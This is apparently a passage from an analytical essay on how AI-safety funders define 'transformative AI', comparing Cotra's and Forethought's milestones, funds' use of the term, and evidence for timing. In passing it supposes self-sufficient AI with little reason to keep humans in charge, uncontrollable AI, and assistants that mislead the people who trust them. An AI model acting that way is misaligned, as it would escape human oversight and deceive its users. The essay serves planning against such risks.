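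A company could also reach the milestone while people are still involved in most of its code changes. Suppose its AI can make 12% of the changes alone, so that without engineers the company would keep about 12% of its output. If AI has made the engineers five times as productive, the company would keep 20% of its output without AI, so it would rather keep the engineers. If AI has made them ten times as productive, the company would keep only 10% without AI, so it would rather keep the AI, even though people are still involved in 88% of the changes. DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up suggests that it was nowhere near this point, but the percentage alone would not rule that out.

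Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes another milestone, a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. The milestone is defined by an ability, but she chose that ability for its consequence, as Muehlhauser did with his tests in 2015. AI that no longer needs people to run power stations or make chips would have much less reason to keep humans in charge. The milestone is a good deadline for finishing preparations, which would need to start much earlier.

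### Other transformations may come first

Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, thinks people who watch only for AGI may miss changes that come before it. Its *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three paths. Each would leave the world in a different state by the time AGI arrived, and would make different work valuable beforehand.

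On the first path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads suddenly to superintelligence, so AGI arrives in a world much like the present one. Forethought would prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown, and would leave most other problems for later. Cotra plans for a similar situation.

On the second path, AI speeds up many industries before it can improve itself without people. Research gets faster but still needs human scientists. Some people become extremely rich and many lose their jobs, so the groups in power may have changed by the time AGI arrives. Useful work would include laws for AI agents roughly as capable as people, and ways to keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

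On the third, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and cooperate. If this goes well, leaders will understand their situation much better than anyone can today, and large agreements that now seem hopeless may become possible. If it goes badly, people will trust assistants that mislead them. Forethought would look for ways to measure how trustworthy these tools are and help the good ones spread.

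Forethought thinks early transformations may also be easier to influence. Only people alive now can work on the first one, whereas later ones can be worked on by people in the future, who may have a great deal of AI labour to help them. Nearer events are easier to predict. Funders might also be able to change the order of the transformations. If better tools for cooperation would make superintelligence safer, a funder could try to get those tools built first.

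Someone who expects the first path can reasonably reply that if AGI comes quickly, nothing else will have time to change the world, and few other people will be preparing for it. Forethought answers that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that existing AI seems close to being able to power some important changes. The evidence of 2026 doesn't clearly favour either side. AI has become extremely good at mathematics and software while adding little to productivity, as we would expect on the first path. But the same could happen on the second path until businesses learned to use the AI they already had.

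Cotra's view is closer to Forethought's than the contrast suggests. She expects weaker AI to spread widely before AI surpasses the best human experts, so crunch time would begin in "a pretty different world". She also warns that AI might become good at improving AI before it is good at diplomacy or philosophy. If so, funders could not rely on a crunch-time reserve to buy some of the work that Forethought wants done early.

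Karnofsky chose a broad term in 2016 partly because AI could bring about a transformation by many routes, with different benefits and risks. He could combine the probabilities of those routes because he wanted to know whether AI should be a priority at all. Once a funder has decided that it should, the combined probability is much less useful. Forethought asks instead which transformation comes first. Two funders might both see a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032, but if one expects a sudden breakthrough in a laboratory and the other expects years of unemployment first, they should make quite different grants.

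Forethought uses "transformative" more loosely. It compares the possible change in how people reason and make decisions to the changes brought by literacy, computers or liberal democracy. Computers would not qualify under the 2016 definition, since they did not change life nearly as much as industrialisation. A funder who took up Forethought's question would need to decide how large an early change must be before it deserves attention.

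### How funders use the term now

More people now use the term "transformative AI", but they refer to its original definition less often. Coefficient Giving's Navigating Transformative AI fund had made more than 480 grants by March 2026, according to a copy of the fund's page in Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy*. Coefficient Giving begins the page by describing a strong possibility that AI will soon outperform humans "in nearly all cognitive domains", a standard based on ability. It adds that AI could be the most important technological development in history. The introduction doesn't mention the agricultural or industrial revolution, though Muehlhauser, who explained the comparison in 2019, helps lead the fund.

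In its post about expanding its AI work, Coefficient Giving says transformative AI may arrive within the next few years but doesn't define the term. Readers could take it to mean AI that can do most work on a computer, or AI that causes a change as large as industrialisation. These might arrive many years apart, so someone checking the forecast in 2030 would not know what to look for.

George Rosenfeld, deputy director of the organisation's work on global catastrophic risks, explains the stakes more fully in *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026). He wrote it to tell his family and friends why he thought the world might be about to change radically. He starts by saying that earlier inventions always needed people to work with them, but AI might be able to do everything people can. He then asks readers to imagine all the change since 1500 happening in five years.

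That comparison describes a larger change than the 2016 threshold, because the five centuries since 1500 include the industrial revolution and much else. The change would also happen far faster. But Rosenfeld offers the comparison as an illustration of what might happen, not as a test. He admits that most economists and policymakers don't take such a rapid transformation seriously, and that in March 2026 he did not yet find AI very useful in his own work.

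Other parts of the organisation use "transformative AI" for smaller changes. In her introduction to the 2026 call for work on global health, Deena Mousa wrote that philanthropists in her field had assumed "relative continuity with the past". A large loss of jobs in one country, for example, could break that continuity without amounting to an industrial revolution.

The term has also spread beyond Open Philanthropy, which introduced it. In 2026, EA Funds, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made over 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. The new one started with about $1 million and is looking for more. It will mostly make grants of under $150,000 to people starting something new, as a form of hits-based giving.

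The managers of EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund never define transformative AI. They mainly want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but will also consider whether AI systems might have feelings that matter morally. On the fund's page for donors, they advise anyone who doubts that AI will be "a particularly transformative technology" to give elsewhere. They use the term as the name of a subject, like "global health". This is enough for the fund because its managers only need to know whether a project is about the effects of advanced AI, and they can judge that without deciding how fast the economy must grow for AI to count as transformative.

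None of these descriptions states the 2016 threshold, though Open Philanthropy's list of staff writings refers readers to Karnofsky's original post for a definition. The omission does little harm when staff are choosing between two safety projects, but it does more harm when they tell donors that transformative AI is near, because donors need to know what the term means to judge whether they agree.

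### What evidence would settle the choice

A milestone is useful as a warning only if the funder has time to act after seeing it. Suppose a stockpile of protective equipment takes three years to build and crunch time lasts 12 months. The funder must start at least two years before crunch time begins, based on a forecast. Computing time for researchers may take only weeks to arrange, so the funder can wait for the milestone. Faster economic growth might still be an early enough warning for many grants if the gap between automated AI research and uncontrollable AI were ten years, but with a gap of two weeks, even crunch time would come too late for nearly all of them.

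The most useful evidence would therefore show how much AI speeds up AI research, and how quickly that speed-up grows. Cotra wants developers to publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they have released a new model. She also wants to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews. This is a better measure than the share of code AI writes, because it shows how much authority people have handed over. The clearest sign would be a developer making discoveries faster than before, though it would come late.

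Developers may not want to publish any of this, because a fast rate of discovery attracts imitators and a slow one worries investors. Cotra suggests that a third party could combine the companies' figures, but there are so few companies that outsiders might guess each company's figures. She would still rather make the information public than send it only to a government office, where a small staff might not understand it in time or persuade anyone to act.

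Outside researchers also have trouble measuring how much AI speeds up research. METR ran a trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and found that AI slowed them down. METR (2026) explains that the trial is now harder to repeat because many developers run several AI agents on different tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measures how much they get done. Some of the replacements METR is exploring, such as automated analysis of the agents' records, could show how AI is used but not how fast research would have gone without it.

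Researchers would have to look outside AI companies to find out whether Forethought is right about the order. Cotra suggests measuring whether a factory that has adopted AI thoroughly, perhaps one that makes solar panels, produces more or better goods. She is also enthusiastic about asking a group of 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters to predict specific events, such as companies reporting that they have slowed hiring because of AI. If factories and medical laboratories speed up while AI research still depends on people, funders should put more of their money toward the early transformations. Cotra's milestone is the better one to plan around if AI research speeds up and little else changes.

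Economic growth may be a poor guide even then. A commenter on Wiblin's summary of the interview pointed out that when AI makes a product such as video nearly free, that product adds almost nothing to GDP, no matter how much of it people make. The commenter suggested tracking energy use or physical output, which also rose during the industrial revolution.

A funder could collect some of the evidence itself by offering a random half of a group of similar grantees extra money for computing, then comparing what the two halves produce over a year. If the grantees with more AI got much more done, the funder would have a reason to start buying AI labour now, before AI research is automated. If they did not, keeping a large reserve for crunch time would depend on the belief that later models will be far more useful to these grantees.
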